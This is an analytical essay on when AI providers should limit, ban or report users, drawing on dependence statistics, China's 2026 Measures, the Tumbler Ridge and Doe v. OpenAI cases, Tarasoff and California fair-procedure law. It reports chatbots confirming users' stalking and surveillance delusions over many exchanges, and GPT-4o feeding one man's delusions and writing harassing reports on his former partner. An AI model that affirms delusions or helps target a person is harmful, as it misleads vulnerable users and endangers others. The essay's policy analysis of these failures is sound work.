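In 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or inventing information. In some of these conversations, Claude answered claims of stalking and surveillance with "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN" over dozens of exchanges. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations.

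Some users asked Claude to write every message to a romantic interest, and received scripts with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted later regretted it because the words did not sound like their own. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

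The researchers rated each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether a user who called Claude a best friend also had human friends, or how long the user had felt that way.

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of people active in a given week showed signs of "potentially heightened" emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote guides to what such conversations look like, reviewed them with outside clinicians, and applied them to real traffic. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rates, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of heightened attachment and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But OpenAI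 warned that small differences in method can greatly change estimates of such rare events.

About 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that The New York Times reported on 29 November and that Faisal (2026) summarises in *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of 1.1 million conversations, which put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of messages. Use may have changed between the two counts, but one counts conversations and the other messages, and they may define the topic differently.

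Asking for advice is also different from obeying it. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아""…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, reports a South Korean survey of 1,110 young job seekers in which 70% had confided in an AI and 76% of those had acted on its advice. People also act on their friends' advice, and few would call that unsafe.

### The rule for psychologists

Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code tells psychologists when to end a service that harms the person it is meant to help. *Risk Management*, a guide from The Trust, a company that sells liability insurance to psychologists, reproduces it in full. The association is revising the code, and the new version was still a draft in August 2026, according to APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

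The first part of the standard requires psychologists to end therapy once it is reasonably clear that the client no longer needs it, is unlikely to benefit from it, or is being harmed by it. Only the clause on harm suits a general AI service. Therapy should stop when the problem it treats is gone, but people can go on enjoying a chatbot they don't need. Ending therapy also stops only the therapy, whereas closing a ChatGPT account cuts the user off from their spreadsheets, recipes and job applications too. A provider that follows this rule should therefore stop the harmful use, such as a romantic role play, and keep the rest of the account open.

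Providers will also find it harder than psychologists to establish that harm is "reasonably clear". A psychologist has met the client, and the same code generally requires psychologists to examine a person adequately before giving an opinion on their psychological characteristics. A provider has only text, some of which may be fiction, written by people who never asked to be assessed.

The second part allows a psychologist to end therapy when the client, or someone the client has a relationship with, threatens or endangers the psychologist. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* says the psychologist may then end therapy abruptly. The equivalent for an AI provider is a user who threatens its staff. A user who only rages at the chatbot does not endanger anyone in this sense.

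The third part requires psychologists to offer counselling and suggest other practitioners before they end therapy, unless the client or whoever pays for the therapy makes this impossible. The Trust advises them to consult someone before they begin ending therapy, offer a series of closing sessions, and see the client through any crisis before continuing.

A provider that wants to withdraw a companion character from a dependent user could copy most of this. A clinician could review the plan, and the provider could tell the user what will change and when, spread the change over several weeks, and suggest people to turn to. The chatbot could hold some of the closing conversations, unless it has been confirming the user's delusions. A provider that uses the first part of the standard to justify ending a service should also follow the third.

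### Limiting an adult for that adult's own good

Unlike a psychologist's clients, most chatbot users did not come for treatment. A company acts paternalistically when it restricts competent adults against their wishes for their own good. Philosophers call paternalism soft when it interferes only with choices that are not really the person's own, for example because of ignorance or illness. Hard paternalism overrides even free and informed choices, and is much more difficult to defend.

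Stopping a chatbot from reinforcing a delusion is usually soft paternalism. A man may keep talking to a chatbot because he falsely believes it has uncovered a plot against him, a belief the chatbot has strengthened. A provider that stops the chatbot from agreeing with him overrides little that he would have chosen had he known the facts.

Emotional dependence is harder to judge, because the user may understand the relationship and still want it. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, compare companions that serve only a user's immediate desires to someone who gives a cigarette to a smoker who craves one but wants to quit. On this view, a provider may hold a user to a limit she has asked for, as a casino may turn away a gambler who asked it to, but it shouldn't guess at deeper wishes she has never expressed.

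A provider has a stronger case for acting when its product fostered the dependence. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) argues that design choices that suggest warmth and personality encourage people to treat chatbots as social beings. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, explicitly optimised it for engagement. Users' approval does not show that the product is good for them. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.

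A company that has profited from a user's habit is in a poor position to defend it as the user's free choice. But this is mainly a reason to change the product, since cutting off the people it made dependent could harm them again. Knox and colleagues judge the harm of an AI companion by comparing it both with having no companion and with having a more responsibly designed one. A provider can often supply the better design itself, so it should not treat cutting users off as the only alternative to leaving the product unchanged.

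However, adults are entitled to make choices that others think are bad for them. They may spend every evening playing a video game or defer to a priest. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. A woman who prefers her chatbot to dating may have thought about that choice more carefully than the provider has.

The provider may also be wrong about who is dependent. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies, which did not show that bonds with chatbots and robots amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies in sensitive conversations, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

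Dependence is also rare, so wrong flags could easily outnumber right ones, as they can with misuse. If a detector caught 90% of the 0.15% of users who showed signs of attachment and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, only about 12% of its flags would be right.

To make fewer mistakes, a provider would have to watch people more closely. To learn whether a user has friends, sleeps properly and goes to work, it would need to connect months of private conversations and perhaps have someone read them. Users who knew this might stop mentioning loneliness or strange ideas, and then the chatbot could not point them to help.

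For some users, the chatbot may also be the only support they have. Kim reports that in an American survey, 27% of respondents took personal, emotional or social questions to chatbots, and half of those said the conversations made them feel better when they were stressed or angry. One respondent said that AI helped them endure lonely moments. Taking the chatbot away would not give that person anyone else to talk to.

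A provider might answer that it is only declining to take part, as a bartender may refuse to serve a drunk, and is not controlling anyone. This is a fair reason for a chatbot to stop playing a role that is hurting the user, but it does not explain why the user should lose the rest of the account.

The objections are also much weaker against mild measures. If a chatbot declines to confirm a conspiracy or mentions a support group, a wrongly flagged user loses almost nothing, so the provider needs little evidence. Before the provider imposes a limit the user does not want, it should have strong evidence of serious harm and good reason to think the user's choice is impaired. An informed adult who is merely attached to a chatbot should be free to accept or refuse any limits the provider offers.

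### China's rule on dependence

China regulates dependence directly through its Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants, study tools and similar services, unless these involve such interaction.

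Article 8 forbids providers from indulging users to the point of causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. It also forbids manipulating users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into addiction. These rules protect adults as well as children.

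Article 18 requires two reminders. If a provider notices signs of overdependence or addiction, it must tell the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind every user to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the two-hour reminder among the duties toward users who show signs of dependence, but the translated article does not contain that condition.

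Under Article 13, Chinese providers' chatbots must try to calm a user with extreme mood swings and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly in danger of self-harm or suicide, or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, rather than only show a helpline number. Article 12 requires providers to collect information such as the user's age and the details of that contact, whereas naming a trusted contact in ChatGPT is optional.

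No article requires a provider to cut off a dependent adult. The closest is Article 24, which requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to take steps such as limiting its features or no longer offering it. Users can copy their chat histories under Article 16 and file complaints under Article 21, which requires the provider to set a deadline for responding. The maximum fine is only 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that if a violation harms someone's life or health. Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a large company than the fine.

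According to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*, the boundary of "continuing emotional interaction" is unclear, and a writing assistant can turn into a confidant. The required safety assessment does not score emotional dependence as a separate category. China's two largest AI apps shut down all user-made companion characters in response to the Measures, whether or not the people using them were dependent.

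Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups by age alone and propose adding mental state as a criterion. The Measures give special protection to minors and elderly people, so a severely depressed 40-year-old gets only the general safeguards. But to apply the proposal, a provider would have to assess users' mental health, which creates problems of error and surveillance.

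American state laws concentrate on minors and suicide. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a suicide protocol and, according to Just Security, to give users they know are minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Laws in Oregon and Washington, which take effect on 1 January 2027, restrict manipulative tactics such as reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, but only for minors. No American statute broadly forbids companies from making adults dependent on AI.

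In *价值嵌入与程序防御*, Xin (2026) compared the laws of New York and California with a draft of the Chinese Measures. In Xin's account, the American laws let users decide how far an artificial relationship should go and leave them to bear the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable within the relationship and regulates how companies design it.

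China's ban on inducing dependence is easier to defend than a ban on being dependent would be, because it restricts companies' conduct and leaves adults free to love a chatbot. Its weakness is enforcement, since a regulator has to distinguish a product that fosters dependence from one that people simply like.

### Reminders, changed replies and time away

There is little evidence that break reminders work. OpenAI added them to long ChatGPT sessions but gave no results for them when it reported on its mental health measures in October 2025. Because users can dismiss a reminder with a click, the reminders do little harm but may also achieve little.

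Reminders that the chatbot is an AI may fail to address the problem at all. Knox and colleagues quote a user of Replika, a companion app, who wrote "I know this is an AI, a program" and still worried about how it would go on without them.

Providers have better evidence that they can change what the model says. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people and to avoid affirming delusions. It estimated that replies that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance became about 80% less common in real use. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable replies. OpenAI did not report whether users became less dependent, slept better or saw more of their friends.

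Changing the model can itself hurt users. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when a companion's personality changes. A provider that suddenly makes a companion colder may cause some of the same distress as a cut-off, even though the account stays open. The provider should announce the change in advance and have the chatbot explain it.

A provider could also limit one feature, for example by turning off romantic role play or capping the hours a user can spend with a companion character. The user would keep everything else, including help with work.

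The closest evidence on such limits comes from a trial of going without AI. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness (β = −0.10, *p* = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (β = −0.16, *p* = 0.02). The longer-break group also spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI.

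This is good evidence that a temporary break can help ordinary users. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, and they had joined a study in which they would get it back. The study does not show what happens when someone loses an AI companion suddenly and against their will.

SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which the users who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. Confiding in a chatbot may have made them unhappy, or unhappy people may confide more. If the second explanation is right, a cut-off would take the companion away from people who were already struggling, without addressing the cause of their unhappiness.

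Providers could learn more by testing limits on users who want them. A company could offer a daily cap to people who feel they rely too much on an AI companion, start it immediately for half of those who accept and a month later for the rest, and ask both groups about their sleep, loneliness and time with friends. It should let anyone who gets worse lift the cap immediately.

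## When other people are in danger from the user

An adult may be free to take risks with their own life, but not with anyone else's. When a user seems likely to hurt another person, the provider has to consider that person, who never agreed to its terms and may not know the conversations exist. The provider can close the user's account, but that may not prevent the harm. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI closed the accounts of a teenager in Canada and a man in California. The teenager later killed eight people. The man got his account back and, according to his former girlfriend, later threatened her life.

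### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account over violent content but did not tell the police. Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, set up a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

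In August 2025, OpenAI said its staff might refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The BBC reported on 27 February 2026 that, after the shooting, the company promised to change its policies. OpenAI told the Canadian government that staff could now refer a user who had not specified a target, a method and a date, and that it would have referred the account it banned in June under the new rule. That spring its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

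Imminence is a sensible test for sending an ambulance, but it works badly for an attack that is eight months away. Nobody can say whether a report to police in June would have saved anyone, since they may have little power over someone who has written violent things to a chatbot without threatening anyone in particular. But police might have known things about the user that OpenAI did not, and only a report would have let them combine that information with what OpenAI knew.

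The ban also meant that OpenAI would see nothing more from that account, such as a date or a photograph of a weapon, that might have changed its mind about calling the police. Once she had another account, the company could be talking to her without realising that it had already judged her dangerous. Closing an account is usually enough to deal with spam, but a person planning violence still has the same grievance and the same access to weapons afterwards.

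Providers shouldn't leave dangerous accounts open in order to watch them, because the model might help with an attack and the company would be running covert surveillance with no judge overseeing it. A better rule is that whoever bans a user for planning violence must also decide whether to tell the police, and record that decision. The provider should keep the conversations in case the police ask for them, and check whether the person comes back.

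Families and survivors have sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States. In September 2026, 30 new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued OpenAI for negligence.

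OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). By November it was arguing that "conversations with AI" deserve the same protection under the First Amendment, the free speech clause of the US Constitution, as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). That argument addresses claims about what ChatGPT told her. It is less clear how it would apply to a claim about what OpenAI's staff did after they found the conversations, because failing to call the police is not speech by a chatbot.

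On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered that the conversations be made public on 8 December, except those about explosives and other weapons. The released conversations may show whether the account OpenAI banned in June contained a plan or only violent fantasies, which matters a great deal to whether the company should have foreseen the attack.

### Doe v. OpenAI

The California case concerns a man's account that OpenAI restored. On 9 April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe filed a complaint written by the law firm Edelson PC (*Complaint*, 2026). She has no direct access to the man's chats. She relies on documents he sent her, emails to OpenAI on which he blind-copied her, and changes she saw in him, so what follows is her allegation, not a court's finding.

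Her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur, spent months talking to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that powerful people were watching him. After she left him, he had ChatGPT write dozens of psychological reports on her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

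| Date | What Doe alleges |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI deactivates his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appeals, and OpenAI rejects the appeal the same day |
| 29 August | OpenAI tells him it "incorrectly deactivated" the account, apologises and restores his access |
| About 31 August | He sends OpenAI's safety team a link to a report naming Doe. Staff reply with advice on logging in, and he answers that it is "a matter of life or death" |
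| About 25 September | He sends Doe a screenshot that lists chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation" |
| 13–14 November | Doe reports him as her stalker and asks for a permanent ban. OpenAI calls her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she hears nothing more |
| 30 December – 6 January 2026 | He leaves threatening voicemails, uses ChatGPT to encode a threat that he sends to her and her family, and texts her, "Who is going to kill you?" |
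| January | Police arrest him, and prosecutors charge him with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court later finds him incompetent to stand trial |
| 8 April | The criminal court orders his release because the state failed to move him to a mental health facility in time |

Doe claims that the account contained both of those chat titles when an employee reviewed and restored it in August. But her evidence for the titles is the screenshot from late September, so the chats may not have existed then. One title may also be innocent. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, thinks that "Fetal suffocation calculation" probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates their babies, though he calls this guesswork in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*. A list of files that the man sent to OpenAI includes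 a paper on that subject, which supports Volokh's reading. "Violence list expansion" is harder to read as innocent, but the title alone doesn't show much about what the chat contained.

The same theory might explain the original ban. Another file on the list analysed a claim of 400 million asphyxiations in the womb every night, and a classifier could mistake a count of imaginary deaths for a plan to kill people. If so, the employee who reversed the ban was right that the user was not building a weapon, but may still have been wrong to restore the account without restrictions. Doe wrote in November that he had been using ChatGPT against her for seven months, so some of the reports about her were probably already in his account in August. A reviewer who checked only whether the label was correct would have missed them.

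OpenAI apologized to the man with the same phrase, "incorrectly deactivated", that it later used with log4j and with customers it had suspended by mistake. Those customers deserved an unqualified apology, but Doe argues that this man took his as confirmation that he and ChatGPT were right and everybody else was wrong. If the reviewer had seen the reports, OpenAI could have told the man that it had found no weapons activity, but that he had broken its harassment rules and could not use ChatGPT to write about Doe.

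The silence after Doe's own report is harder to defend. By then OpenAI had the earlier flag, his strange emails and a complaint from the woman he was writing about. It might have investigated without telling her, but her lawyers say the account stayed active and unrestricted until they intervened in April. Bloomberg Government reports that OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with her report five months earlier, unless the company meant the news of his release.

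### A court order to keep someone off ChatGPT

In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), Doe asked the court to order OpenAI to block any new accounts, tell her if the man tried to get back in, alert the police, warn anyone else he had threatened, and give her his complete chat logs. OpenAI had offered only to suspend him and take some steps against new accounts.

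On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man locked out until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April. The accounts were already closed, so the lockout mainly stopped OpenAI from reversing its decision again. The outcome of the May hearing does not appear to have been reported.

Volokh has no constitutional objection to OpenAI choosing to cut the man off, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not private companies. But a judge is part of the government, and the Supreme Court has held, most recently in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone's speech. Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to close the Gmail account of someone suspected of using it for crime. In an earlier post, The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he noted that Doe's lawyers had discussed the burden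 on OpenAI but not the man's right to use ChatGPT to create speech.

At the hearing, OpenAI did raise that right, according to the research assistant who attended for Volokh. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime for registered sex offenders to use social media sites open to children. OpenAI argued that barring a person from ChatGPT for every purpose, including looking up information, would also be far too broad.

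*Packingham* gives that argument only partial support. North Carolina's law barred a whole class of people, including those who had finished their sentences, from much of the internet. Kahn's order covered one man and one company for about three weeks, and concerned a tool he had allegedly used to commit the harassment. The Supreme Court also left states free to pass narrower laws against specific conduct, such as contacting a child. But the people on North Carolina's register had been convicted of a crime, while this man had not, and Doe's lawyers acknowledge that the court had dismissed the charges against him.

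Volokh's other objection is more persuasive. The man was not a party to the case, so he had no chance to argue against the order. OpenAI made a free speech argument that helped him, but it was defending itself. Sending him a notice might not have been enough, because another court had found him incompetent. An emergency can justify acting before anyone has heard from the user, but Kahn could have appointed a lawyer to speak for him soon afterwards. Volokh himself accepts that such an emergency order may sometimes be justified.

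The order to hand over the logs deserved at least as much care as the suspension. The court could reopen the account on 7 May, but it could not make lawyers forget what they had read. The man had told Doe that he had spent thousands of hours on ChatGPT, much of it apparently about his body and state of mind. Doe needed only the small part about threats to herself and others. She had good reason not to let OpenAI choose the relevant passages, given its record with the account, but a neutral person appointed by the court could have read the logs and told her about the threats.

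### The therapist's duty to protect

Therapists have faced the same problem for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He told the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and two months later Poddar killed her.

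Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) California's Supreme Court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they determine, or by the standards of their profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. Depending on the case, that may mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

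The need for an identifiable victim matters for Tumbler Ridge. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood and did so within a day. The same court held that the county had no duty to warn local families because he had not threatened any particular child. If Van Rootselaar named no target in June 2025, even a Californian therapist might have had no duty to warn anyone, although the therapist could still have chosen to call the police.

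In *Doe*, the victim was identifiable and had told OpenAI who she was. Warning her would have achieved little, since she already knew that the user was stalking her. She needed OpenAI to stop helping him and to preserve the evidence for the police. The *Tarasoff* duty covers steps like these because it is a duty to protect, not just to warn. But anyone else he had threatened in the chats might have needed a warning.

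American courts have not settled whether a chatbot company has any such duty. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The law does not generally require people to protect one stranger from another. *Tarasoff* made an exception because of the therapist's relationship with the patient, and a provider's relationship with each user is much less close.

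One of Doe's claims against OpenAI is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. She can make this claim without showing that OpenAI was like a therapist, because it depends on what the company knew when it supplied the tool. It fits the decision to restore an account better than it fits a failure to call the police.

The other big difference is that a therapist hears every threat a patient makes in a session, while nobody at OpenAI reads most conversations. It would be unfair to hold the company responsible for every sentence its software processes, but a duty that began only when an employee understood the danger would reward companies for not looking. *Tarasoff* avoids this by also covering danger that a competent therapist should have realised. Nobody has yet written an equivalent standard for the people who review chatbot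 accounts. A reasonable first version would cover accounts that the company's own system has flagged for violence or that a named victim has reported.

### When to tell the police

The judges in *Tarasoff* accepted that therapists would give some unnecessary warnings, because other warnings might save lives. But a therapist sees perhaps a few dozen patients, while ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose one user in 100,000 writes something in a year that sounds like a plan to hurt people, and ten of those 9,000 users would really do it. A provider that reported them all would send the police after 8,990 harmless people.

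Careful review would help a lot. If trained staff cleared 95% of the harmless users and recognised nine of the ten dangerous ones, they would make about 460 reports a year, which police forces around the world could handle. But only about 2% of the reports would concern someone who was going to attack, so the police would have to treat each report as a reason to make enquiries, not as evidence of a crime.

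Some of these mistakes would do serious damage. A new mother with obsessive-compulsive disorder may describe unwanted thoughts of stabbing her baby, which horrify her and which she doesn't want to act on. She needs treatment, and a visit from armed officers could frighten her out of ever mentioning the thoughts again. In some countries, a report could hand a dissident to the government he was ranting about. A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists who had to give warnings, and that untreated patients would commit more violence. Reporting angry chatbot users might have the same effect on them.

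OpenAI's old test kept reports rare by requiring an imminent threat. The new one will probably catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it leaves more to staff judgement. Staff should look for signs that a user has moved from talking to preparing, such as getting a weapon, studying a particular building or following a real person, and give these more weight than shocking language. At least two people should agree before the company contacts the police, unless someone may be about to die. The report should include the threatening passages and what the police need to find the person, but leave out the rest of the user's chat history.

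Privacy law is less of an obstacle to such reports than it may seem. The Stored Communications Act, a federal law that restricts what some companies may disclose about their customers' messages, lets them give the messages to the authorities in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. It has no such exception for sending the messages to the person under threat, so a company that thinks the Act applies to it might warn that person of the danger and leave the police to share the details.

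It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. OpenAI invoked it to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations sealed, but Corley found that the company had not shown that it applied to ChatGPT. She also dismissed what she called a "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law, noting that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest and that neither its government nor the police had asked her to seal the material. OpenAI had its own reason to want secrecy, since it was defending itself against negligence claims. A living user whom the company reports by mistake has a far stronger claim to privacy than a company facing a lawsuit.

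### The victim's part in an appeal

An appeal usually involves only the provider and the user, even though somebody else may get hurt if the provider wrongly grants it. A wrong rejection keeps an innocent person locked out. The overturn rate doesn't distinguish between a reversal that helps the log4j project and one that helps a stalker.

Doe could not have taken part in the August appeal, because OpenAI did not hear from her until November. Her report should then have reopened the case. When a provider restores an account it closed over possible violence, it should treat the decision as provisional and review it if a victim comes forward. It could also restore the account in stages. OpenAI could have immediately returned the man's files and let him use the account for ordinary tasks, while a specialist read what he had been writing about other people.

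Criminal courts offer a model for the victim's role. The federal Crime Victims' Rights Act gives victims the right to timely notice of the accused's release and the right to be heard at any public hearing on it, but the judge decides. A provider could likewise let someone who has reported a user add evidence before it restores his account, and tell her if it restores it. She would not need to see his chats. Doe got a polite email and then had to guess whether her stalker still had access to the tool he was using against her.

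The provider also has to tell the user what he is accused of. It can usually describe the conduct, such as writing and circulating false psychological reports, without revealing who complained. If the description would identify the complainant, the provider should ask her whether she is safe before telling him. While she makes arrangements, it should limit his account based on the evidence in the account itself.

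A victim's report alone should not be enough to ban a user, because stalkers can file reports too. The man's documents portrayed Doe as manipulative and abusive. If he had complained first, a company that believed every report might have banned her. OpenAI could have checked Doe's complaint, because she had given it his name and email address. A reviewer needed only to open his account and search for her name.

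## How much process a private company owes

If a government agency had run ChatGPT, the man in Doe's case could have argued that the US Constitution entitled him to a hearing before he lost his account. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Neither amendment applies to private companies, and the Supreme Court has refused to make an exception even for an electric utility.

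### A disconnection in York, Pennsylvania

The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Company* (1974) describes how Metropolitan Edison, a private utility, cut off the power at Catherine Jackson's home on 11 October 1971. The company had closed Jackson's own account a year earlier over unpaid bills, then supplied the house under the name of another occupant, who later moved out. Nobody had paid since he left, though Jackson said she had received no bills. Four days before the cut-off, an employee told her that someone had tampered with the meter. She denied knowing about it and asked the company to put the account in the name of Robert Jackson, later identified as her 12-year-old son. The company gave her no further notice before cutting off the power.

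Jackson may well have owed the money. She sued for damages and for continued power until she had received notice, a hearing and a chance to pay. She lost by six votes to three. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the Constitution would apply only if there was a "sufficiently close nexus" between the state and the company's decision. Pennsylvania regulated the company closely and may have protected it from competition, but had not ordered it to cut off customers in this way. Supplying electricity, unlike running elections, was also not a job that only governments had traditionally done.

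*Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison*, Gillman, Graber and Whittington's abridged version of the case for students, includes Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent. Marshall accepted that private businesses often have a good claim to be exempt from constitutional rules, because society benefits from variety and individual choice. But he thought those values were irrelevant when the company was "the only electric company in town".

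An AI provider is further from the state than Metropolitan Edison was. No public commission approves its terms, and it has competitors, so even Marshall's argument would not help most users. The Constitution could still matter if an official pressed a company to ban someone, or if a public body provided the service itself. A state university, for example, is part of the government, but a student whose AI account it withdrew would also have to show that the law entitled her to the account.

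### California's exception for powerful private bodies

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in California, where judges have developed a right to "fair procedure" against some private organisations. In 1888 the state's highest court ruled against a tailors' union that had expelled a member for an offence punishable only by a fine. In 1944 it upheld an order against a union that controlled the labour supply at a shipyard and refused Black workers full membership. Later cases extended the principle to associations of orthodontists and to a hospital that trained surgeons.

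The broadest modern statement is the California Supreme Court's *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000). Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, was on MetLife's lists of preferred providers, the doctors it had agreed to pay for treating its customers. His contract let either side end it "with or without cause" on thirty days' notice, which MetLife gave him in July 1992. When he pressed for a reason, MetLife said he failed its malpractice standard, which excluded any doctor with more than two lawsuits or $50,000 in payouts. Patients had sued him four times, all before MetLife signed him up. Three had dropped their claims and the fourth had settled for $713,000. MetLife did not respond to his request for a hearing. Potvin said that other insurers then dropped him and that he kept only "a small fraction" of his patients.

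In Potvin v. Metropolitan Life, the court held by four votes to three that an insurer owes a doctor fair procedure if it has "power so substantial" that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in an area. The insurer's decision must then be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", even if its contract allows removal without cause. Potvin still had to prove at trial that MetLife had this much power. An insurer that removes a doctor might not be protected by giving thirty days' notice, although that notice usually protects a doctor who stops treating a patient.

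Justice Janice Rogers Brown, dissenting, thought the test unworkable. She argued that an insurer could not know in advance whether it was powerful enough in Riverside or Fremont for the test to apply, so it would have to give everyone a hearing or stop trying to control costs. She also asked why doctors should get this protection when bank and textile workers could lose their jobs without it.

No general AI provider clearly meets the *Potvin* test today. After his ban, log4j could have kept studying televisions with a competitor's model, or with an open model, which anyone can download and run. The test also depends on how a ban would affect an ordinary member of the occupation. If most programmers could have switched, a programmer who built her whole business on one provider's model could not win just by showing that the ban had ruined her.

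The doctrine also protects mainly economic interests. In *Vaughn v. Barnett* (2011), excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeals court rejected a claim by people removed from office, because the removal had not affected their economic interests. On that reasoning, a user who lost a diary or a companion character would have no claim, however much the loss hurt her.

A ban could come closer to meeting the test if providers shared lists of banned users, since one company's mistake might then exclude someone from all of them, much as other insurers allegedly followed MetLife. Because Anthropic forbids giving banned people access, a banned programmer might also struggle to find work in a region where most software firms required Claude, like the shipyard workers whom the union shut out. The doctrine might even cover a provider's refusal to open an account, since a California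 appeals court has let doctors sue some insurers for damages for unfairly refusing to admit them to a network, according to the law firm Nelson Hardiman (2008). But a footnote in *Potvin* limits the decision to insurers' lists of doctors, so a user would have to persuade a court to extend it.

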